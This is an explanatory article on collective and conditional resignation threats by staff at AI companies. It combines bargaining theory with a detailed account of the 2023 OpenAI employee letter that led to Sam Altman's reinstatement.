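# Collective and conditional resignation threats at AI companies

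## What is a collective resignation threat?

A collective resignation threat is a joint statement by staff that they will leave their employer unless it meets a demand. Usually, the demand is that the company reverse a decision to which a large part of its workforce objects. The best-known example in artificial intelligence dates from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the company's 770 employees threatened to quit in response.

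That dispute was about who should run the company. Since then, people inside and outside the industry have asked whether researchers who think a new model is dangerous could use the same tactic to stop their employer from training it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from late 2026, argues for strikes, joint refusals and threats to quit, and urges staff to act quickly because AI systems may soon be able to do their jobs. The discussion mostly concerns frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

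### The four parts of a threat

A collective resignation threat has four parts: the people who make it, their demands, the event that prompted it, and what they say they will do. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* describes all four in the case of the OpenAI letter. Top executives and other staff signed the letter in response to Altman's dismissal, demanding that every board member resign and that Altman get his job back. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which they said had offered all of them jobs.

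The letter was vaguest about what its signers would do. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", as quoted by The Guardian, but also that they would leave "imminently" unless the board stepped down, as City AM reported. The first phrase left them free to stay, while the second was close to a promise. Signing did not bind anyone to resign, which probably helped the organisers collect names quickly. This did little to weaken the threat because the jobs available at Microsoft made leaving believable. Without such jobs, a board could more easily ignore the same wording.

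### Related forms of protest

An open letter is a public request with signatures, and unlike a resignation threat, it states no action the signers will take if they are refused. In April 2026, hundreds of AI researchers at Google signed one urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI systems out of classified US defence work, according to organisers cited in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed another, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so it was hardly a threat to him.

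Open letters are easy to sign, but they are also easy for management to ignore. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) quotes an anonymous Google DeepMind employee who said that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each and had given "non-answers" when staff raised the matter at company meetings. This is one campaigner's account, but it explains why some staff began to look for a stronger way to apply pressure.

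In a walkout, staff stop work for a few hours or a day. About 20,000 Google employees did this in November 2018 to protest how the company had handled accusations of sexual harassment against executives. A strike has no fixed end. Hollywood's screenwriters struck from May to September 2023 and returned to work after their union reached a deal with the studios. Strikers mean to keep their jobs, whereas people who resign withdraw their labour permanently. Resigning hurts the company more, but it leaves the staff with nothing further to withhold.

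A research strike is narrower. Staff stay employed and may do other work, but refuse work that improves the company's AI models. Workers at Google DeepMind's London office raised the possibility in May 2026, during a campaign for union recognition (an employer's acceptance that a union bargains for a group of staff). An employee told The National that they would discuss stopping work on improvements to Gemini, Google's AI model and chatbot. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the campaign included research strikes, in which employees would not work on core products. Both reports describe a plan rather than a strike already under way.

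An employee can also refuse one project and carry on with the rest of the job. DeepMind's organisers want this as an individual right, for work that staff object to on moral grounds. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), written on 1 December, before the union ballot, reported that the organisers mainly had in mind technology that lets armed forces automate killing. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI orders its researchers to adopt a model design that humans find harder to monitor, and the whole team refuses.

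Several people can resign at around the same time without coordinating. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers who built safety measures at leading AI companies had publicly left within a single week. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left at about that time with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. Resignations without a stated demand give a company no condition to meet. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of racing towards catastrophe, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said, according to Fortune (2026). Their support made his warning more credible, but they did not resign with him.

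A conditional pledge is a promise, made before any dispute, to quit or stop work if a stated event occurs, often only if enough others have promised too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal of May 2026, contains a draft pledge in which each signer agrees to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months, provided that at least N employees from each of the frontier AI companies sign. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signers would not have to resign and could take a holiday or do any other work that does not advance AI capabilities. The promise takes effect once enough people have signed, regardless of what the companies have done. A pledge could instead depend on a red line, an act by the company that the signers have named beforehand as unacceptable.

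These forms are not sharply distinct, partly because the employer's response can turn one into another. In 2024, according to The National, Google fired 28 employees who had taken part in protests against Project Nimbus, its joint contract with Amazon to supply the Israeli government and military with cloud and AI services. If a company responded to a research strike that way, the strike would become a mass departure, even if the strikers had never threatened to leave.

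### What the disputes are about

The removal of a leader is probably the easiest decision to organise against, because it happens on a known day, everybody hears of it, and the board can reverse it. A military contract is also signed on a particular date, although the work under it may be secret.

Decisions to train or release a model are harder to contest. Training takes months, many employees see only a small part of it, and colleagues who have read the same test results disagree about the danger. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which relays a late 2026 report by the news site Axios, describes researchers and executives at the two companies as divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted a pause in training.

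Another possible trigger is a dropped safety commitment. A company can abandon a commitment so gradually that it is hard to say when it was broken. In September 2026, AI companies made commitments about pacing their work, including one to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Astral Codex Ten proposes that staff demand the evaluators by a fixed date. Staff would then at least know when the company had missed the deadline.

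### Who decides, and what holds staff in place

A demand has to reach someone who can grant it. In most companies, the chief executive decides what to build, release and sell. The board of directors appoints and can remove the chief executive. Investors supply the money and, if their shares carry votes, help choose the board.

AI companies depart from this pattern in ways that matter to anyone drafting a letter. A non-profit's board controlled OpenAI in 2023, so the company's investors could press for Altman's return but could not vote the directors out. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were still pressing for his return as the staff letter circulated. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the April letter about defence work went to Pichai, not to DeepMind's own management.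 OpenAI also has several bodies that deal with safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to three of them in October 2026, a week after the company dismissed the three researchers: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They chose these bodies because they are responsible for overseeing safety, though they may not have the power to reverse a decision.

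Staff have bargaining power because few people can do their work. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a good AI researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars and argues that if a dozen of the top ones threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate, whatever the law required. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, claims that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, making it hard to keep and hire the people they need. Both writers want staff to use this power, so their estimates deserve some caution, and a claim about the dozen best researchers does not extend to the average employee. Competitors' behavior is better evidence. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported that three days after Altman's dismissal, the chief executives of Microsoft and Salesforce were both trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

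In economics, a party's outside option is what it gets if a relationship ends. For a researcher this is usually another job, and for the company it is the replacement staff it can find. A threat to leave is strongest when the signers have a good outside option and the company has a poor one. Both options can change. If AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), the company gains replacements it does not have to recruit. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027.

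Pay, however, discourages employees from resigning. Technology companies pay part of a salary in shares, or in options to buy shares, which the employee comes to own in stages, commonly over four years. Until then the equity is unvested, and an employee who leaves forfeits it. Suppose a researcher receives a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. If the company's value has tripled by then, she gives up $7.5 million. The employees of a fast-growing company can therefore have a great deal to lose when their work is most in demand.

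A rival company that is keen enough to hire an employee may offer her a grant to replace what she loses by quitting. An employee who leaves the industry on principle gets no such offer. Two employees with identical contracts can therefore lose very different amounts by quitting, depending on where they go next.

### Exit and voice

The standard vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and the State* distinguishes two active responses to discontent with an organisation. Members can stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he called voice, or they can leave, which he called exit.

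*Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) points out that exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) can go together. A threat to leave uses exit as a form of voice. The signers are still at work and still talking to management, which listens because they might leave. Once they carry out the threat, that conversation ends, which is why a series of separate resignations, however dramatic, gives the people who left so little influence over what the company does next.

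Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* models the distinction using game theory. In the model, exit is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is the members' capacity to take part in setting that policy. It is also costly, but it earns members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit, which is the total that both sides save when nobody leaves.

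Suppose a mass departure would cost a company $100 million and the change its staff want would cost $30 million. The company would lose less by making the change than by losing the staff. It would lose even less if a $5 million gesture were enough to keep them. Leaders who merely foresee an exit will look for the cheapest gesture that works, while staff who can bargain over the policy have a chance of getting more.

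This logic fits disputes over pay better than disputes over safety. A researcher who believes that a training run could kill a great many people is not seeking a share of the savings, so the company can't easily use money to persuade her to drop her threat. She may see a partial concession, such as longer testing before release, as a real reduction in the danger or as no reduction at all. But if she is the only employee who holds these beliefs, the company can probably manage without her.

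## Why does a group's threat weigh more than one person's?

A company that can easily manage without one researcher may be unable to manage without two hundred, even if none of them is more valuable than she is. Call L(m) the company's loss if m people leave at once. This loss includes the cost of finding and training replacements, the work left undone in the meantime, and whatever a competitor gains. If every departure did the same damage, L(200) would be 200 times L(1).

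The damage usually grows faster than the number of people who leave. When one member of a team of ten leaves, the other nine take on her work, and at least one of them probably knows why she wrote the code as she did. If eight leave, the remaining two cannot cover for them, and neither may be able to explain the code to a newcomer. Replacing them also takes longer, because the company has to go further down its list of candidates and has fewer experienced people to interview and train new hires.

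### When is it cheaper to give in?

Let C be the cost to the company of granting the demand, and p the probability that the staff will carry out their threat if it refuses. A company that cares only about money should give in when

p × L(m) > C.

C includes more than the immediate expense, since giving in once may invite further threats. The condition also assumes that everyone stays if the company grants the demand.

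Suppose, using invented numbers, that meeting a demand would cost a company $300 million and that losing m employees would cost it m^1.3 million dollars. One departure then costs $1 million, and doubling the number of departures multiplies the loss by about 2.5. A researcher who threatens to resign alone will fail even if the company believes her, because it would rather lose $1 million than $300 million. If 200 people leave together, the loss is about $980 million. The company should give in if it is certain they will leave, and also if it thinks the chance is 50%, since the expected loss is then $490 million. If each departure instead cost a flat $1 million, losing all 200 would cost only $200 million, and the threat would fail even if the company were certain they would leave.

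If management puts the chance of a walkout at 20%, the expected loss drops to $196 million and the company refuses. With these numbers, the signers need management to think the chance is at least 31%.

Management may instead expect only some of the signers to leave. If it is sure that 80 of the 200 will go, it expects to lose about $298 million, which is just too little to make it give in. If it sees a 40% chance that all 200 will go and otherwise none, its expected loss is $392 million, which is enough. The average number of departures is 80 in both cases, but the loss grows faster than the number of departures, so the signers do better if management expects them to act as a block.

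The size of the demand matters as much as the number of people making it. On the same invented curve, 81 people who were certain to leave could win the $300 million demand, but it would take just over 700 to make the company cancel a model worth $5 billion to it.

### Who gains by bargaining together?

Whether the loss grows this way depends on how well employees can stand in for one another. *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) models a firm that negotiates with each employee separately, when no contract binds either side to a wage or a job. If talks with one employee fail, the firm loses her output and must renegotiate with the others, who know that it has one person fewer to fall back on. Each employee's pay therefore depends on how well the firm could do without her, without her and a colleague, and so on until no staff are left. The firm's profit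 is an average of the profits it would make with every number of staff from zero to the full team, if it paid them all only what they could earn elsewhere.

*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), an earlier working paper by the two economists, illustrates what this means for a union. Two workers together produce 6 units, and neither could earn anything elsewhere. The table compares a pair who can partly cover for each other with a pair who need each other.

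| | Pair who can cover for each other | Pair who need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Output with one worker | 4 | 2 |
| Output with both | 6 | 6 |
| Output lost if one leaves | 2 | 4 |
| Output lost if both leave | 6 | 6 |
| Firm keeps, bargaining separately | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Firm keeps, bargaining with a union | 3 | 3 |

The firm's 3.33 units are the average of its output with no workers, one worker and two workers (0, 4 and 6). A union can withdraw all 6 units at once and gets half of them, so the first pair gain by joining one. In the second pair, each worker can do most of the damage alone, so they would get a third of a unit less by threatening jointly through a union than by threatening separately.

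Horn and Wolinsky's *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988) had already found this pattern in a different model, in which two groups of workers decide whether to organise jointly before bargaining with a firm. They do so if they are substitutes (one group can do the other's work) but not if they are complements (each group's work depends on the other's). Aghadadashli and Wey (2015) reached the same conclusion for two unions that negotiate one after the other. If their members are perfect substitutes, the firm settles with the first union and shuts out the second.

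A firm can protect itself against single resignations by hiring people it barely needs. In another of Stole and Zwiebel's examples, one worker produces 6 units, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. With one worker, the firm pays a wage of 4 and keeps 2. With two, it pays each 2.33 and keeps 2.33. Hiring the second worker raises profit because it weakens the first worker's bargaining position. It also means that a single departure lowers output by 1 unit instead of 6. But if both leave, the firm loses all 7 units, so spare staff don't protect it against a joint resignation.

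It is less certain how the gains are divided among the workers. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found an error in the 1996 analysis of a firm that negotiates with its workers in turn. In the corrected version, workers who bargain early get more than those who bargain late, because part of an early worker's pay comes out of the later workers' wages. The averages in the table still describe stable wages, meaning wages that neither side would want to renegotiate. But if the correction applies to a dispute over a joint letter, the first signers to accept a private offer may do best, which gives management an obvious way to break up the group.

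### How replaceable are AI researchers?

A resignation's effect on a firm is hard to measure because people often resign when the firm is already in trouble. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) avoids this problem by studying deaths. The economists used German social security records to identify about 34,000 full-time workers under 65 who had died with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. All had worked at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. The economists matched each firm with a similar one where nobody had died and compared what happened next.

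After a worker died, the firms made only 0.4 extra hires on average in the first year, and the surviving colleagues' pay rose by about 0.6% relative to the comparison firms. This suggests that replacing people was not easy, because otherwise the firms would have hired someone and left everyone else's pay alone. The rise was larger for colleagues in the same occupation as the person who died, presumably because the firms wanted to keep people who could do the same work.

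From these responses, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. The lowest figure allows for the possibility that colleagues earned more because they worked longer hours. In surveys, employers typically put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. The estimate was roughly twice as high where the local market for the worker's skills was thin, although the underlying differences in pay were not statistically significant.

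The same data offer much less support for a steeply rising loss. In the main estimate, total hiring costs rise with the number of hires to the power of 1.06, which is barely steeper than a straight line. If the 200 departures in the invented example followed that curve, they would cost about $275 million, and the company would refuse the $300 million demand even if it were sure that everyone would leave. So recruiting costs alone probably don't explain the extra weight of a joint threat. The rest has to come from lost knowledge and from work that nobody can cover. The German figures can't show how large those losses are when several people leave together, because the economists left out firms where more than one worker died in the same year.

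The firms in the study also differed from AI companies in other ways that limit how well its results apply. The average firm had 14 employees, half the firms were in manufacturing, and the typical worker had done an apprenticeship and earned about €30,000 a year. The effects were strongest at the smallest firms, so a company with thousands of staff should find it easier to absorb a single exit. But few people know how to train the most capable AI models, and Jäger and colleagues point out that a worker who moves to another employer may recruit former colleagues. It seems safe to assume that AI researchers are costly to replace, but the German percentages are only a rough guide to how costly. For a researcher paid $1 million a year, they would imply a cost of $650,000 to $2.8 million.

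AI researchers are probably both substitutes and complements. Fifty engineers who work on the same training code can cover for one another, so they have much to gain by acting together. The few people who understand an entire training run are more like the pair in the table who need each other, since their absence holds up everyone else. The German data are consistent with this. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations tended to lose pay, although the estimates are imprecise.

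People who are that hard to replace can bargain well alone, and many have presumably done so when negotiating their pay. They may also lose something by bargaining collectively. In the model from Taschereau-Dumouchel's *The Union Threat* (2010), a union lowers the firm's profit but also narrows pay differences among its workers.

All of these models are about pay, though, which a company can raise for one person alone, whereas canceling a training run affects every researcher on it. A star who could get an extra $5 million for herself would still need the others to win a $300 million change of policy, even if she would do better negotiating her salary without them.

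### Would they really leave?

The other term in the condition is p, the probability that the staff will do as they say. Leaving hurts the people who leave, so management has reason to suspect a bluff. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can make such a threat believable through commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down. A researcher who has signed a contract with another employer makes a stronger threat than one who is still deciding, because she has fewer options. Promising in public to leave has a similar effect, because she would lose face by staying.

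The commitment does not have to be complete. Schelling (1980) has a chapter on "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", and the idea fits a staff letter well. The organisers may not know how many signers will leave, and may be unable to stop them once they start talking to other employers. Management then faces a risk that nobody fully controls, and in the invented example a 31% risk was enough.

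Even if both sides know the stakes, they may not settle before anybody leaves. Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, showed that a union may strike for several periods before reaching a deal, even when both sides are rational and know everything relevant. Their model covers only strikes, however, and a company that gives in after a mass resignation may find that some of the staff have already settled in elsewhere.

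The economist Mancur Olson identified a more basic difficulty, the free-rider problem, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit goes to everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to obtain it, each member is tempted to leave the effort to others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 researchers would each forfeit $2.5 million by leaving, and that each would pay $10 million for the change they are demanding. Together they would give up $500 million for something they value at $2 billion. But if one researcher's departure raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, it is worth $100,000 to her, far less than the $2.5 million she would forfeit, so she is better off staying and hoping the others leave.

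The problem is worse for safety than for pay, because most of the people who would benefit from a safer model do not work for the company. Olson thought that large groups usually need a separate reward or penalty to get their members to contribute. Among colleagues, this might be the respect of those who signed or the embarrassment of being the only one who did not. Employees also differ in their personal thresholds, meaning how many others must act before they join.

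One advantage of a threat over other kinds of collective action is that the signers lose nothing if it works. If the company refuses, each signer must decide whether to give up $2.5 million when her own departure will probably not change the outcome. Managers can work this out too, so a long list of signatures may impress them less than the signers hope. Managers have more to fear if a rival has offered to cover the signers' losses.

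Some researchers have a reason to leave even if doing so won't change the company's plans. A researcher who wants no part in building a model she considers dangerous can achieve that only by leaving, whether or not her colleagues do. Olson's argument barely applies to her, so management should believe her threat to resign.

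## How did OpenAI's staff overturn a board decision in 2023?

In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, although hardly any of them seem to have wanted to go. Within five days, the board agreed to reinstate him.

### From the dismissal to the letter

On Friday 17 November, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Sam Altman on a video call that he was fired. This account comes from 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine article that retells a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Sutskever was one of four directors who voted for the dismissal, 4–0 according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg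 Brockman, a co-founder, from the board, and he then quit the company.

The board's only public reason for dismissing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) also quotes a memo in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in communication, not to malfeasance or anything related to safety. Employees therefore had very little reason to accept the loss of their leader.

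The directors explained their decision more fully in court. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as saying that the decision resulted from "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than a single cause. Before the vote, Sutskever had written a report for the other directors in which, according to Piedmont Exedra, he accused Altman of persistent lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AI that is at least as capable as people across most tasks). Most of the staff knew nothing about this in 2023, and they complained in their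 letter that the board had never produced written evidence.

Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, quit on the Friday in solidarity with Altman. McCauley said in a deposition covered by Piedmont Exedra that others had told the board that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". On Saturday night most employees publicly declared their support for the two men, according to SemiAnalysis. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He also said that the directors had briefly discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but practical obstacles ended the talks.

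Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had been chief executive since Friday, but by Sunday the board was looking for someone to replace her. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces the text messages she and Altman exchanged that day. He asked whether the team should send its letter to the board, and she replied that it would make no difference because the directors did not care if everyone quit. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

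Just before midnight, Altman told Murati that she and her colleagues needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". The idea probably did not start with him, since his earlier question suggests that a letter was already being prepared. But he encouraged it while his own job was at stake, and he was discussing it with the most senior executive still at the company.

### Microsoft's offer

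Murati's colleagues had somewhere to go because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had spent the weekend preparing to hire them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that because the staff were planning to quit en masse, he offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other employees who left. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by Saturday Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ them. The legal work took less than 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar.

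Reports differ on whether the public offer came on Sunday or Monday. Both dates can be right, because late Sunday in California was early Monday in New York, and Fortune (2023) reported that the announcement came a few hours before the US stock market opened.

*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. That was about a third of investors' valuation of OpenAI at the time. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band". He did not want Altman and the others to start their own company or join Google or Musk's xAI.

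Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. In his late-night texts, Altman told Murati that if they failed to win the company back, they would still have a new venture with "the compute and the ip" (intellectual property). Researchers who resign from an AI company normally leave its computers and models behind, but OpenAI's researchers could have expected to continue much the same work under the same boss.

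### What the signers demanded and promised

The letter went to the board on Monday 20 November. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signers wanted every current director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". They accused the directors of incompetence, of negotiating in bad faith, and of replacing Murati against the company's interests.

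The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. Two sentences later, they wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They set no deadline and did not say how many of them had to leave or who would decide when.

Sutskever's name was the most surprising on the list. He was demanding that all the directors resign, himself included, although The Irish Times noted that he did not say he would leave the board. In a public apology the same day, he wrote that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). His change of mind left three directors holding out.

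He testified in 2026 that he had signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and called it "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Other possible reasons are less flattering. Staff had put him under growing pressure over the weekend, according to The Irish Times, and techyes reports that he owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time. He said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing them. The collapse he feared would also have wiped out much of their value, so his signature alone isn't enough to establish why he signed.

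### How many people signed?

News reports from that Monday count between "nearly 500" and 747 signatures because they describe the same letter at different times of day. The shares in the table are out of 770 employees, the figure in most later reports.

| Time on Monday (Eastern) | Signatures | Share of staff | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 505 | 66% | Engadget |
| 11:45 a.m. | More than 650 | 84% | Maginative |
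| 2:11 p.m. | More than 700 | 91% | Maginative |
| 6:58 p.m. | 737 | 96% | Maginative |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

The first reports also used a smaller total of 700 employees, so their count of 505 signers came to 72%, which makes early support look slightly stronger than it was. Maginative does not name a time zone, but its times fit the other reports if they are Eastern. Engadget reported more than 700 signers by 2:33 p.m. Eastern, and Martha, in *Over 700 OpenAI Employees Threaten to Resign Unless Board Steps Down*, reported about 734 at 5:10 p.m.

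About 200 people added their names between the first count and early afternoon. Fewer than 50 did so during the rest of the day, which left only 23 employees who had not signed.

### The settlement

Late on Monday, the directors had seen the list but were still prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the talks cited by The Irish Times. Accounts differ on whether they agreed to Altman's return on the fourth day or the fifth, probably because the two sides reached the deal overnight on 21–22 November.

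The signers got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman resigned, but D'Angelo stayed. The signers had suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as directors. Taylor became chair, but the other new seat went to the economist Larry Summers. When Taylor (2023) introduced himself as chair on 30 November, he named only "Adam and Larry" as colleagues on the board, so neither Altman nor Brockman had regained a seat.

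Staff had less influence over who replaced the directors than over their removal. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others, and said he had mostly proposed general business leaders. Taylor said the outgoing board technically made the appointments.

### Why did the board give way?

The most useful evidence is the testimony of Toner, one of the directors the threat was aimed at. She said that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave en masse and had given Altman much more leverage. She also said that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. She has an interest in explaining why she gave up, but admitting that an investor's offer to hire the staff changed her mind doesn't flatter her, which is a reason to believe her.

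Her second remark suggests that the offer did more than make the threat believable. The directors of a non-profit do not lose money when employees leave, so the harm they had to weigh was damage to the mission. According to the signers, the board had told the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner had said this, or something even more direct. A director might well take that view if the company's collapse would end its research. But once Microsoft had promised to hire everybody, the same people would continue the research after a collapse, at a company with no non-profit board above it. Toner did not put it this way, but it would explain why the offer mattered so much to her.

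The directors also lost the support of the executives they would have needed to rebuild. Murati had told the board about problems with Altman's management, yet she was the first to sign the letter, according to 中国企业家杂志. In testimony recorded for the trial, she still accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of sometimes deceiving her. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever signed too, so two of the people who had supplied the case against Altman were now asking for his return.

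Outside the company, Thrive Capital led an effort among OpenAI's other investors to bring Altman back, and some were looking into legal action. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit on his first day. Customers were also approaching rivals in case OpenAI failed. Because investors could not vote the directors out, their threats mattered less than those of employees, who could leave at any time.

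Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign believable, but the threat also depended on employees being willing to leave. An offer to hire 770 people would not have frightened the directors if they had expected only ten to accept it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also denies demanding Altman's reinstatement, and said at the time that Microsoft would do well whether Altman worked at OpenAI or for him. His denial needs some caution because Microsoft was a defendant when he testified.

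### The share sale

Many employees had a large financial interest in Altman's return. When the board dismissed him, OpenAI was close to completing a tender offer, in which investors would buy existing shares from employees and other shareholders. Best of AI reported that a group led by Thrive Capital was to buy up to $1 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. HRKatha put the previous valuation, from April 2023, at about $28 billion, so the price had tripled in about eight months.

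If current employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, since former employees and other investors could sell too. According to Best of AI, equity packages were typically worth about $2 million over four years. Shares worth $2 million at the April valuation would have been worth about $6 million on paper at the new price.

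The dismissal put the share sale in doubt. Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, spoke to three former employees who had planned to sell and who, by Saturday, expected the sale to fall through or go ahead at a lower price. After Altman returned, the deal was back on track, and employees got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the sale was completed that February at the original valuation.

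The share sale gave employees a strong reason to sign the letter but less reason to actually leave. If the letter worked, they could sell their shares at an $86 billion valuation. If it failed and they went to Microsoft, they might have nothing to sell and would depend on Microsoft to make up the loss. According to Best of AI, Microsoft had verbally promised to match their pay, but some doubted that it would. Microsoft's own employees, who had been through layoffs and a salary freeze, were angry about the idea of matching OpenAI pay.

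McCauley said that OpenAI's non-profit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. But OpenAI also paid its staff in equity, so hundreds of employees the board could not do without stood to lose money from its decision.

### Was it a bluff?

After Altman's return, current and former employees told Business Insider that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft, which they saw as slow and bureaucratic. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another person said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Wccftech covers the same report and adds that some staff felt pressured to sign the letter.

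These accounts all come from one news report and a handful of anonymous people, so they can't show how common such feelings were among the 747 signers. They are plausible, though, because by Monday afternoon anyone who had not signed was in a shrinking minority, and Altman would be their boss again if he won. The last 200 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to quit than the first 500.

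But an employee who disliked the idea of working for Microsoft might still have gone there. Suppose the board had refused on Tuesday and a hundred of her colleagues had left with Altman. If she stayed, she would be working for a chief executive appointed two days earlier, at a company that was losing its best people, and her shares might be close to worthless. Microsoft, or one of the rivals trying to recruit her, might then look like the better choice. Three senior researchers had already quit before Microsoft offered anyone a job.

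I don't think the evidence shows that every signer was ready to leave or that the letter was an empty threat.

Many of the people who signed the letter were probably bluffing, but the directors couldn't tell how many. Even if only a third of the signers had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people within days.

### Would it work against a chief executive?

The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the staff made them reverse the decision by threatening to resign, without a union, a lawsuit or a strike. The case is a weaker precedent for safety disputes than it looks, because nearly everything that helped the staff would work against people trying to stop a training run.

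In 2023 the dismissed chief executive encouraged the petition, and the chief technology officer signed it first. Employees who object to a new model, by contrast, would be opposing the chief executive, who would see their names and could dismiss them or hold back their promotions. Their demand could also lower the value of their own shares. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's researchers because they would keep building AI models, so it would have had far less reason to offer $29 billion for a team that wanted to stop.

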